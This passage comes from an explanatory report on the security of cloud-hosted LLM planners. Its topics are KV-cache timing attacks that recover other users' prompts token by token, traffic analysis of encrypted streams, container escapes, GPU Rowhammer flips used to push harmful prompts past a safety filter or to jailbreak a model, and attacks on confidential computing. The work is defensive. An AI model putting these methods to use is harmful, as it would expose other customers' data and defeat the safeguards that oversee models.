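In the last row, the chance of reaching the right machine at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%, and multiplying this by 0.75 gives 66%. A stage that is unlikely to succeed therefore protects a system only if the attacker can't easily keep repeating it. A cloud provider could do more good by limiting or noticing repeated attempts to land on a particular machine than by making each attempt slightly less likely to work.

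An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage. *Cascade* lists other software flaws that could replace the one in the demonstration, so fixing that flaw wouldn't necessarily break the chain.

### Defences that fail together

The chain formula also applies to defences. If an attack has to get past two of them, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. A defender who multiplies two separately measured failure rates assumes that the defences fail independently.

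*Cascade* reports that, without any memory fault, the filter blocked 63% of the harmful prompts that the main model had failed to refuse, and the other 37% got past both. This conditional rate is a better measure of the value of adding the filter than its success rate on all harmful prompts, because the model would have refused many of those prompts anyway.

Defences can also share a cause of failure. Suppose this common cause arises in a share *c* of attacks and defeats both defences. In the remaining attacks they fail independently, with probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>. Then

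P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub>

If two defences each fail in 5% of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of attacks. But if a common cause defeats both in 2% of attacks and each fails independently in about 3.1% of the rest, each still fails in 5% overall, while both fail in about 2.1%, more than eight times as often as before. Adding a third defence with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.0%, because the common cause would still defeat every such defence in 2% of attacks, however many were added.

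The October attack on LiteLLM shows how this can happen. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally put in a public code repository in May. Staff quickly noticed and removed the key from view but never cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform where LiteLLM ran its own agents and found a GitHub token that let the agents propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full permissions, far more than the agents needed.

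With those permissions, the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM's rules at the time required one engineer to start a release and another to approve it. The attacker changed the release process to use a lookalike repository, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (2026) that the resulting package used Python's startup process to steal credentials, much as version 1.82.8 had in March.

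The two engineers' approvals were not independent, because the same leaked key led to both tokens. LiteLLM nevertheless wrote, during its investigation, that the attacker had overcome "multiple independent security controls". Until earlier that week, a release had instead needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule to publish updates more often. The leaked key would not have given the attacker that device, but someone with the owner's permissions might have found a way to remove the requirement.

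## How can a shared AI cloud leak one customer's data to others?

The cloud provider, not the hospital, installs and updates most of the software that runs the robot's planner. The provider's machines also process other customers' requests, so another customer may be able to learn what the hospital's nurses ask for without stealing a password or deceiving the planner.

### Why providers share machines and cached work

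Large models run on expensive processors called GPUs, which one customer rarely keeps busy all day. Providers therefore process requests from many customers together in batches. They also try not to compute the same thing twice.

A language model answers in two stages. In the prefill stage, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the decoding stage, it adds the remaining tokens one at a time, using lists of numbers called keys and values that it has computed for every earlier token. The key-value cache stores these lists so the model doesn't have to recompute them. According to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), each decoding step for a text of *n* tokens takes *O*(*n*<sup>2</sup>) work without the cache and *O*(*n*) with it.

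The cache takes up a lot of memory, roughly 1 MB per token according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Prefix caching saves memory and time by reusing one stored copy for every request that begins with the same text. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so reuse stops at the first difference. For example, "Take the box to ward 4" and "Take the box to ward 7" can share everything up to the number, but "Please take the box to ward 4" shares nothing with either because its first word is different.

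Different customers' requests often begin with the same text, for example because the customers use an application whose developer puts the same instructions in front of every request. Chu and colleagues measured reuse between users at 9%, 25% and 63% in three collections of prompts.

### Guessing a prompt one token at a time

If the start of a prompt is already in the cache, the server can skip that part of the prefill stage, and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) describes how an ordinary customer can use this time difference in an attack. Suppose several hospitals rent the same robot service. The attacker has an account at one of them and knows the standard text that precedes every delivery request.

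1. A nurse at another hospital sends a request that names a patient, and the server caches it.
2. The attacker sends the standard text followed by a guess at the first token of the name.
3. The attacker measures the time to the first token of the answer. A fast answer suggests that the guess matches text in the cache.
4. The attacker keeps a correct guess, adds a guess at the next token and tries again.

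The attack is practical because it confirms each token separately. Let the secret be *n* = 10 tokens long and the model's vocabulary contain *V* = 100,000 tokens. Someone who had to guess the whole secret at once would face

*V<sup>n</sup>* = (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>50</sup>

possibilities. Someone who can confirm one token at a time needs at most

*n* × *V* = 10 × 10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup>

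guesses, and far fewer if a language model suggests likely tokens first.

The delay is hard to measure. One extra matching token saves very little time, and the attacker can't repeat a guess for a better measurement, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own text in the cache. Pennas and colleagues found that the gap between a match and a miss grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster GPUs, and on a busy server it almost disappears, because waiting in the queue takes longer than the computation that the cache saves.

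### PromptPeek

Wu and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by observing the order in which answers came back. Their attack, PromptPeek, targets the serving engine SGLang, which by default gives priority to the waiting requests that have the longest prefix already in the cache.

The attacker uses their own language model to generate likely next tokens, then sends these candidates between two groups of identical dummy requests that end in a very unlikely token. The server processes some of the dummies first and caches their text, so the dummies still in the queue match the cache completely. A correct candidate matches as many cached tokens as the dummies do, so the server answers it between the two groups. Wrong candidates match one token less, so the server answers them last.

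Wu and colleagues ran the attack on their own server, which ran Llama 2 13B on a single 80 GB GPU. To measure the attack's cost, they simulated one victim who sent 1,333 prompts from three collections. The table gives the average recovery figures and the range of costs across the collections.

| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Share of the text recovered | Average guesses per token |
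|---|---|---|---|
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 99% | 50–132 |
| The user's input and the answer, but not the template | 98% | 91% | 18–59 |
| Nothing | 95% | 81% | 126–212 |

The 95% includes partial successes. Without prior knowledge, PromptPeek recovered 1,075 of the 1,333 prompts completely, or about 81%. It did much worse on the 180 prompts from an online marketplace, which contained emojis, typos and odd formatting, recovering only 56 in full.

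A few difficult tokens account for most of the guesses. Over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 for an attacker with no background knowledge and 24 for one with some. Filling in a fitness template with a user's gender, age, weight and height took 60 guesses in total.

These counts leave out the dummy requests. Each group of dummies must be larger than the server's maximum batch size. With a limit of 16, as in Wu and colleagues' standard configuration, every round needs at least 34 dummies. At one candidate per round, 60 guesses would require more than 2,000 dummy requests. Testing more candidates per round reduces this number, but a provider that limits or monitors bursts of near-identical requests would still have a good chance of stopping the attack.

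PromptPeek also recovered less text once more than 200 simulated users were active, because their requests pushed older text out of memory. An attacker usually can't target a particular victim unless that person's prompt contains something recognisable, such as a name or a company's own template. Wu and colleagues didn't try the attack on a public cloud, where the attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's. The results are strong evidence that SGLang's default design leaked, but don't show how often an outsider could read a particular hospital's requests.

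Like PromptPeek, the timing attacks in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) target the key-value cache. They also target semantic caches, which reuse earlier work for requests with a similar meaning. Chu and colleagues put their average success rate at 89%, with about 113 requests needed per token.

### Separate caches and selective sharing

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache. vLLM, another serving engine, has supported this since version 0.9 through the `cache_salt` field, listed in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). Requests can share cached text only if they have the same salt.

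Chu and colleagues found that separate caches slow the service, increasing the time to the first token by 2.3–8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3–38.9% for one with 70 billion. Adding random delays is a poor alternative because an attacker needs only a timing difference that shows up over many requests. To hide that difference, the provider would have to slow the fast answers until they resembled the slow ones, which would give up most of the benefit of caching.

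For servers that sort their queue as SGLang does, Wu and colleagues suggest giving priority only to requests that match at least *M* more tokens. The attacker would then have to guess *M* tokens together, and the maximum number of guesses would become

(*n* / *M*) × *V<sup>M</sup>*

when *M* divides *n*. For the 10-token secret and *M* = 2, this is 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> instead of 10<sup>6</sup>. The improvement is much smaller for predictable text. If the right token is always among the attacker's ten best candidates, two tokens cost at most 100 guesses instead of 20.

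Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, shares only text that seems harmless. All newly cached text starts as private. Fixed rules look for obvious personal data such as phone numbers, a small model screens the rest, and a larger model checks doubtful cases. These checks run in the background, so they don't delay the answer. If someone later appears to be probing a shared piece of text, SafeKV makes it private again. Compared with separate caches, it reduced the added delay by up to 40.58% and served up to 2.66 times as many requests in a given time. *CachePrune* (2026) also shares only the parts of the cache that it classifies as non-sensitive.

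A system of this type can protect only the secrets it recognises. "Leave Friday's morphine at the side entrance" contains no name or number, but it would tell a thief when and where to find the drug. CacheSolidarity monitors how users reuse text instead of what the text contains. It records which user first caused each piece of text to be cached, flags the opening text of prompts when several users reuse it in a suspicious way, and blocks further reuse of that text. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than with separate caches.

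CacheSolidarity blocks reuse only after detecting it, so an attacker can presumably confirm a little text first. To reduce overhead, it also turns its protection off when cache matches and misses take about the same time. That could be unsafe on a server that sorts its queue by cached text, because PromptPeek can detect a match from the order of the answers even when response times don't differ.

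Both systems' figures are best cases, measured against separate caches. Separate caches are probably the better choice for the hospital, because a robot can wait slightly longer for its plan and nobody has to decide which requests are sensitive.

### What providers do

Prefix caching is now standard. Pennas and colleagues list OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot among the companies that use it. In a 2025 comparison, Chu and colleagues report cache lifetimes of 5 minutes for Anthropic, 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI, an hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek. A longer lifetime gives an attacker who can reach the cache more time to guess.

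The best evidence on which providers share caches is an audit by Gu and colleagues, cited in *From Models to Services* (2026), that covered 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. Using timing differences, they detected prompt caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache across users. The same differences revealed something OpenAI had kept secret, the type of architecture behind one of its embedding models, which turn text into vectors. The audit is now about two years old, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether its provider still shares a cache.

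If the provider offers a "separate" cache, the hospital also needs to know who shares it. With one cache per organisation, outsiders can't probe it, but a staff member with access to the same service might still work out which patient a colleague's request was about.

### Topics that leak through encryption

Someone who can watch the network traffic doesn't need an account with the provider. Chat services usually stream their answers, which means they send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the words but not the size of each message:

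size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + *C*

where *C* is a constant. The sequence of sizes and pauses therefore depends on the answer. Earlier research by Weiss and colleagues, also covered in *From Models to Services*, used it to reconstruct 29% of the responses in assistants' traffic and infer the topic of 55%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an observer, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network, could pick out conversations on a chosen topic, even from services that send several tokens together. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings. They held out 20 of the 100 versions for the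 final test.

Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

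McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they estimated 100% precision at 20% recall. This figure is less certain than it looks. If *r* is the recall and *f* the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

Even if the test had used all 11,716 unrelated questions, a single false alarm would have reduced precision at 20% recall to about 19%. So 100% precision means that a fairly small test produced no false alarms. An internet provider watching millions of conversations would probably get some. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that these estimates are projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data.

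McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each message, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to make changes or didn't respond.

Padding reduced the score for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. An attack with a score this high can still be impractical. In the original tests, the same service's best score was 93.4%, but its projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%, so nearly every flagged conversation would have been a false alarm. The attack is easier when the observer watches one person already under suspicion, because the topic is then much less rare among the conversations being watched.

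Padding also leaves the timing of the traffic visible. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. Without message sizes, a classifier identified the kind of task 54.0% to 58.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. With sizes, it reached about 86%. The researchers ran the models on their own server, so the experiment doesn't test the providers' fixes.

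Microsoft advises worried users, among other things, to choose models that don't stream their output. The robot's integrator could easily do this, since nobody reads the plan as it appears. An observer would still see roughly how long each plan was and when the robot requested it.

### Escaping from a container

Timing attacks work even when the barriers between tenants are intact, but sometimes those barriers fail. A container needs help from its host to use a GPU. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides this help through a hook, a small program that runs with high privileges on the host just before the container starts.

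In 2025, the security company Wiz publicised a flaw in the hook, CVE-2025-23266, under the name NVIDIAScape. The hook accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files a container starts from. A customer could supply an image whose settings made the hook load the customer's own code, which would run with full control of the host before the container started. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit by stopping such settings from reaching the hook.

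*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) found that the attack still worked at multiple providers in 2026. The code escaped its container, but the host was itself a virtual machine, which added a second barrier that the testers didn't try to break. If a provider had separated its customers only by containers, the same escape would have exposed their programs and data.

### A missing check in Azure AI Foundry

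Large providers also make mistakes this serious. Azure AI Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running AI applications and agents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reported on 18 September that a critical function of the platform had lacked authentication, so an unauthorised attacker could have used it over the network to gain higher privileges. The flaw, CVE-2026-85889, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Security researcher Rémy Marot reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it and knows of no attacks that used it.

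In its short description, Microsoft does not say whether the extra privileges would have given access to other customers' data. The September flaw was at least the third access-control flaw in the platform within six months. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32213* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, records one from April that also scored 10.0, and Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes one from May in agents published to Microsoft 365. Customers could do nothing about the September flaw themselves, and no action was required of them once Microsoft had fixed it. A fix to a shared cloud service protects all its customers at once, but until then the same missing check leaves them all vulnerable.

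### Tests of 25 AI clouds

Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs). Between April and July 2026, they tested 32 clusters of machines from 25 providers. They used the access a customer would have, compared software versions with public security bulletins and checked how the providers had configured networks, storage and monitoring. They also used AI models to build demonstrations of known flaws. They did not look for new flaws, and some of those they found had been public for more than three years.

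One provider gave customers a dashboard for monitoring their machines. It displayed only each customer's own data, but the access key it used could read every customer's logs and measurements, including project names, GPU use and counts of requests to models. The provider's customers included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.

Other failures involved InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers and uses partition keys to determine which machines can see one another. One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition active, so the testers could list 532 machines and endpoints, including other customers'. At another provider, the testers could see 80 machines on the network, although their own four couldn't reach each other.

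At least one machine had an open link from the server to its network card. These cards are small computers with their own operating system, and providers use them to keep customers separate. A customer with full control of the server might be able to alter the card, and the change would remain after the provider wiped the server for the next customer.

In the worst case, a provider used one shared set of Kubernetes management software for all its tenants, against the advice of the company that made part of it. The software was more than two years out of date, network rules didn't block traffic between tenants, and a service that controls each machine was reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible ways to run code in another tenant's environment. They built an attack using one of them in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own.

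Another tenant on that infrastructure sold access to open-weight models. An attacker could have read its customers' prompts and perhaps changed the models' answers. If the robot's planner had been one of those models, a false plan could have arrived from the correct address over a properly encrypted connection. The door tool could have caught it only by checking the command itself. This is another reason to limit what the planner can do, even if nobody ever gives it misleading input. A customer can face a similar danger when an attacker breaks into the provider itself.

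Before publishing, SemiAnalysis told the providers about the flaws and either waited for written confirmation of a fix or checked the fix itself. It named no provider whose isolation had failed, though it did name Azure for an outdated NVIDIA driver. The article mostly describes individual cases without counting how many of the 25 providers had each flaw, so it can't support an estimate of how common the flaws are, despite the "most" in its title. SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies, which is a possible conflict of interest, but its detailed accounts of what the testers could see make the individual findings credible.

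A hospital can't use the article to avoid the worst providers, but it can ask any provider the questions that the testers asked. It could require a virtual machine around every container, separate management software for each tenant, and a clean installation of both server and network card between customers. Nanos and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories already go further by renting whole clusters of machines and generally giving the cloud operator only read access to its own systems.

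## What can attacks on the hardware do, and how far does confidential computing protect?

A hospital can ask its cloud provider for separate virtual machines and clean installations, but these protect its data only if the underlying hardware is secure. Memory must keep what programs write to it, and the processor must not leak the data it is processing. Researchers have broken both conditions. Some of their attacks needed only a rented account, while others involved physically tampering with the hardware using a soldering iron.

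### How reading memory can change it

DRAM, the main memory of a computer or GPU, stores each bit as a charge in a cell. The cells leak, so the memory controller has to refresh them every few dozen milliseconds. Opening a row of cells to read it makes nearby rows leak a little faster. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets attackers change memory they have no permission to read or write, as long as they have their own memory next to it.

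Memory makers have added a defence that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many decoy rows along with the one they are using for the attack.

A model's weights are a sensitive target because one bit can change a number enormously. A common format for weights, 16-bit floating point, has one bit for the sign *s*, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. The value of an ordinary number is

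(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*e*−15</sup> × (1 + *m*/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has *s* = 0, *m* = 0 and *e* = 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would give about 0.5005.

Any weight smaller than 2 has a top exponent bit of 0, and nearly all weights are that small. The attacker therefore needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. The flip makes the weight so large that it dominates every sum it enters, and the later layers of the model receive meaningless values.

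### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. This is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and some clouds rent it out. Hammering four banks (blocks of memory) produced eight bit flips. The built-in defence could track 16 rows per bank, so bits flipped only when the attack hammered at least 17 rows in a bank.

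In the attack on a model, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU. The attacker finds a cell in their own memory whose bit they can flip, then frees that memory so that the memory manager gives it to the victim. The researchers tried this on five image classifiers, moving the victim's memory 50 times so that the flip hit different weights, and reported the worst result. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. With one of the flips, the average relative loss of accuracy passed 99% after eight attempts, so severe damage did not require all 50. Two other flips always hit the fraction bits of a weight and reduced accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

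A planner with this kind of damage would probably produce gibberish, and the robot would stop. An attacker would need more precise bit flips to take control of the robot. Research cited in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 25 targeted flips to jailbreak a language model.

Bit flips can also do damage outside the weights. The memory fault in *Cascade*'s chained attack changed a safety filter's input, and Banerjee and colleagues compared three ways of changing it to let harmful prompts through. Flipping a bit in the harmful word turned it into a different word and got 82% of the prompts past the filter. Making the filter ignore the harmful word worked for 72%. The third method gave a random word such enormous influence that it outweighed the rest of the prompt, and the attacker didn't need to know where the harmful word was. This method produced the 94% figure used in their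 estimate for the whole chain.

In 2026, three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, used bit flips to alter a GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. An ordinary program could then take over the whole machine. In August, GPUThor caused far more flips. The table shows the flip counts with error correction turned off, scaled up from counts per bank.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
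|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Earlier attacks opened the important memory row about as often as the decoy rows. GPUThor found that the GPU merges repeated reads from one group of threads, so its attack spreads the reads over several groups. It also found that the built-in defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals. Together, these findings let the attack open the important row up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

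### Why error correction stopped being enough

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised owners to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). On these cards, ECC apparently adds a check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte chunk and detect two, but if three flip, it may change the data to another wrong value. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

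That was a reasonable price while flips were rare. If *N* flips land at random among *M* chunks, the expected number of chunks with two flips is roughly

*N*<sup>2</sup> / (2*M*)

GPUHammer's eight flips were spread over half a gigabyte, or about 34 million chunks, so the formula gives a chance of around one in a million for a double flip. GPUThor caused about 94,400 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte on the A5000. The formula predicts about 265 double flips for that card, and the attack produced 306, along with two triple flips. Because the formula squares the number of flips, double flips increase much faster than total flips as attacks get stronger, which weakens ECC.

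With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives about half that rate, based on one bank. Each error kills every program on the card and forces a reset. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as it can in a cloud, an error after each hour of running would keep the card, and any robot whose planner depends on it, out of service about 23% of the time.

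The researchers also took full control of the host computer with ECC on. They needed four days to find suitable bit flips, after which the attack took less than two minutes. They did this on a card they owned, with no other tenants.

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among research institutions, relays NVIDIA's new advice to combine ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. According to OSG, NVIDIA thinks this can "block or substantially limit" the takeover. "Limit" is more accurate, because the IOMMU stops only one of the two routes in the GPUThor paper. The other route still works because it uses a triple flip that ECC doesn't detect, though the researchers found only one such error on the A6000 with ECC on.

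None of these flips occurred on a GPU that NVIDIA designed for data centres. GPUHammer found none on the A100, and GPUThor found none on the A10, A30, L4 or L40. Neither paper reports a test of the newer H100. But some data centres also use workstation cards. The GPUThor team rented its A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on.

The clean results are encouraging but not conclusive, since the A6000 also looked nearly immune a year before GPUThor. A hospital should ask which GPU its planner runs on and whether anyone else can run code on it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, which prevents these attacks on other tenants because they need the attacker's data to be in memory rows next to the victim's.

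### What the hardware reveals

A side channel leaks information without changing anything. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast caches, so a program can time its own reads to infer which parts of a shared cache another program has used. These caches are part of the processor and serve every program on it, unlike the cached prompts that PromptPeek exploited.

GPUs leak in similar ways, and Lin and colleagues cite attacks that recovered pixels and model parameters. Banerjee and colleagues point out that someone may also be able to infer an agent's decisions by monitoring the data that passes between the parts of a compound system.

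Some processor flaws leak data more directly. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned about three such flaws in AMD's Turin server processors. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) explains that an attacker with code on the same processor core might infer data from other programs or the operating system's kernel. AMD had previously said that two of them didn't affect this generation. Google rates the issue as medium severity, and neither company has reported any attacks.

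Google has already blocked attacks between virtual machines, and between a virtual machine and its host. To block attacks within a virtual machine, customers must themselves install a fix from the maker of their operating system, then stop and start the machine, because a reboot isn't enough. The robot's integrator would need this second fix if the planner's software shared a virtual machine with a sandbox for code that the planner writes. Without it, hostile code in the sandbox might read the planner's secrets.

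### Confidential computing, step by step

The defences so far leave the provider's administrators in charge of the machine. Confidential computing is meant to stop them from reading what runs on it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects part of a program. If the integrator ran the planner in a protected virtual machine, four things would happen:

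1. Isolation. The processor marks the virtual machine's memory as private and blocks other software, including the hypervisor, from reading it. This removes the tenant who has escaped from a container and the administrator who would copy the memory with a software tool.
2. Encryption. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. Someone who unplugs a memory module or listens to its wires gets only encrypted data.
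3. Attestation. The processor produces a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The integrator checks both, which exposes a provider that runs altered code or leaves the protection off.
4. Release of secrets. Only after this check does the integrator send the key that unlocks the model's weights, and the hospital its patients' names.

The GPU needs protection too. NVIDIA's confidential computing assigns whole GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, which also prevents other tenants from running Rowhammer programs on them. The slowdown depends partly on how much data must be encrypted between the processor and the GPU, so the integrator would need to measure it with the robot's own requests.

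Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. A planted ward notice would mislead a planner protected by confidential computing as easily as an unprotected one, and the provider could still switch the machine off.

### Reading prompts from the pattern of memory use

The hypervisor can't read the private memory but still manages it. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses that control to recover conversations from a model inside a TDX virtual machine. The attacker controls the host's software, perhaps as a dishonest administrator, and has a copy of the base model, but has no physical access and can't send the model any questions.

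The attack exploits a way of saving work. Part of each layer of a language model computes a sum

*y* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>*

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of neuron *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* a list of weights. In some models most of the activities are zero, so the software can skip those weights. Which weights it reads then depends on the text.

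The host temporarily blocks pages of the virtual machine's memory. When the model accesses a blocked page, the processor notifies the host, so the attacker can tell which weights were used but not what they contain. This gives the attacker a pattern of active and inactive neurons for each token. The attacker then uses their copy of the model to compute the patterns for likely tokens, in descending order of likelihood, and keeps the first token whose pattern matches.

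Monitoring 100 neurons was enough to recover prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95. BLEU measures overlap with the original text and has a maximum of 1. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible, since picking one token out of 100,000 takes log<sub>2</sub>(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. A neuron that is active for 10% of tokens provides at most about 0.47 bits, so 100 neurons could provide up to 47. If the model had a private add-on that the attacker didn't know, 400 neurons were enough. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7–7.2%, which a customer might not notice.

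Jo and colleagues attacked a model running on ordinary processors, where the software skipped inactive neurons. A service that reads every weight for every token would not leak the pattern of skipped neurons. The robot's integrator could choose such a service only if the provider disclosed how its software reduces computation.

Other researchers have built general tools for this kind of observation. One traces the memory use of TDX machines down to single cache lines, the small blocks in which processors fetch data. In *TDXRay*, AMD says it considers these techniques known and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, and recommends code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. In *SNPeek*, it gives a similar answer about a tool that traces AMD's own protected machines, though it notes that its newest processors have features to reduce the leaks. These answers leave a gap for customers,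 because confidential computing is supposed to protect them from a malicious hypervisor.

### Two attacks with cheap equipment

In 2025, researchers attacked the encryption itself by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for DDR5, the current type of memory, from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier research had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They also had to modify the operating system's kernel to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could observe.

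Their attack relies on the encryption being deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The attacker can't decrypt a value but can recognise it when it appears again. When a processor signs an attestation, it uses a secret number *k* and looks up entries in a table, each chosen by a few bits of *k*. Recognising the encrypted entries reveals *k*. In the type of signature involved, the private key *d* follows from

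*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

where *r* and *s* are the two public parts of the signature, *h* is the fingerprint of the signed message and *n* is a public constant.

Chuang and colleagues could use Intel's attestation key to sign a report stating that any code was running under TDX. They presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran a language model's software without any protection, and the checks still passed. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

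Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, works on older DDR4 memory with a module that costs less than 50 euros. The module behaves normally until a switch is flipped, then redirects memory addresses. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with an older copy (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) acknowledges that the researchers gained "arbitrary read/write access" to memory protected by SGX.

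Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also says that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

### Does protected memory prevent tampering?

*Cascade* is too broad in claiming that TDX, SEV and NVIDIA's confidential computing don't prevent tampering because they lack data integrity protection. AMD's SEV-SNP, whose technical paper has "integrity protection" in its title, is meant to stop a malicious hypervisor from altering a virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA's practice of giving each customer whole GPUs also blocks Rowhammer attacks from other tenants, though it works by separating tenants rather than by checking the data.

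The claim is much stronger for physical tampering. AMD concedes that an attacker with physical access to the motherboard could compromise the integrity of protected machines. Chuang and colleagues explain that the makers dropped integrity and replay checks from memory encryption when they moved the technology from PCs to servers, where it had to cover far more memory.

Encryption makes tampering harder to control. In the mode that Intel uses, changing one encrypted bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block, so an attacker could no longer precisely change one harmful word into another in a safety filter's input. But the version of the *Cascade* attack that only needs to give a random word an enormous weight might still work, since scrambled numbers are often large. Banerjee and colleagues did not test their attack on encrypted memory.

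### Is physical access a fair exception?

The makers' reply is partly reasonable for a guarded data centre, where neither an outside hacker nor a remote administrator can insert a circuit board into a server. Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of people a hospital has to trust. But the hospital must still trust the provider, which controls both the building and the kernel.

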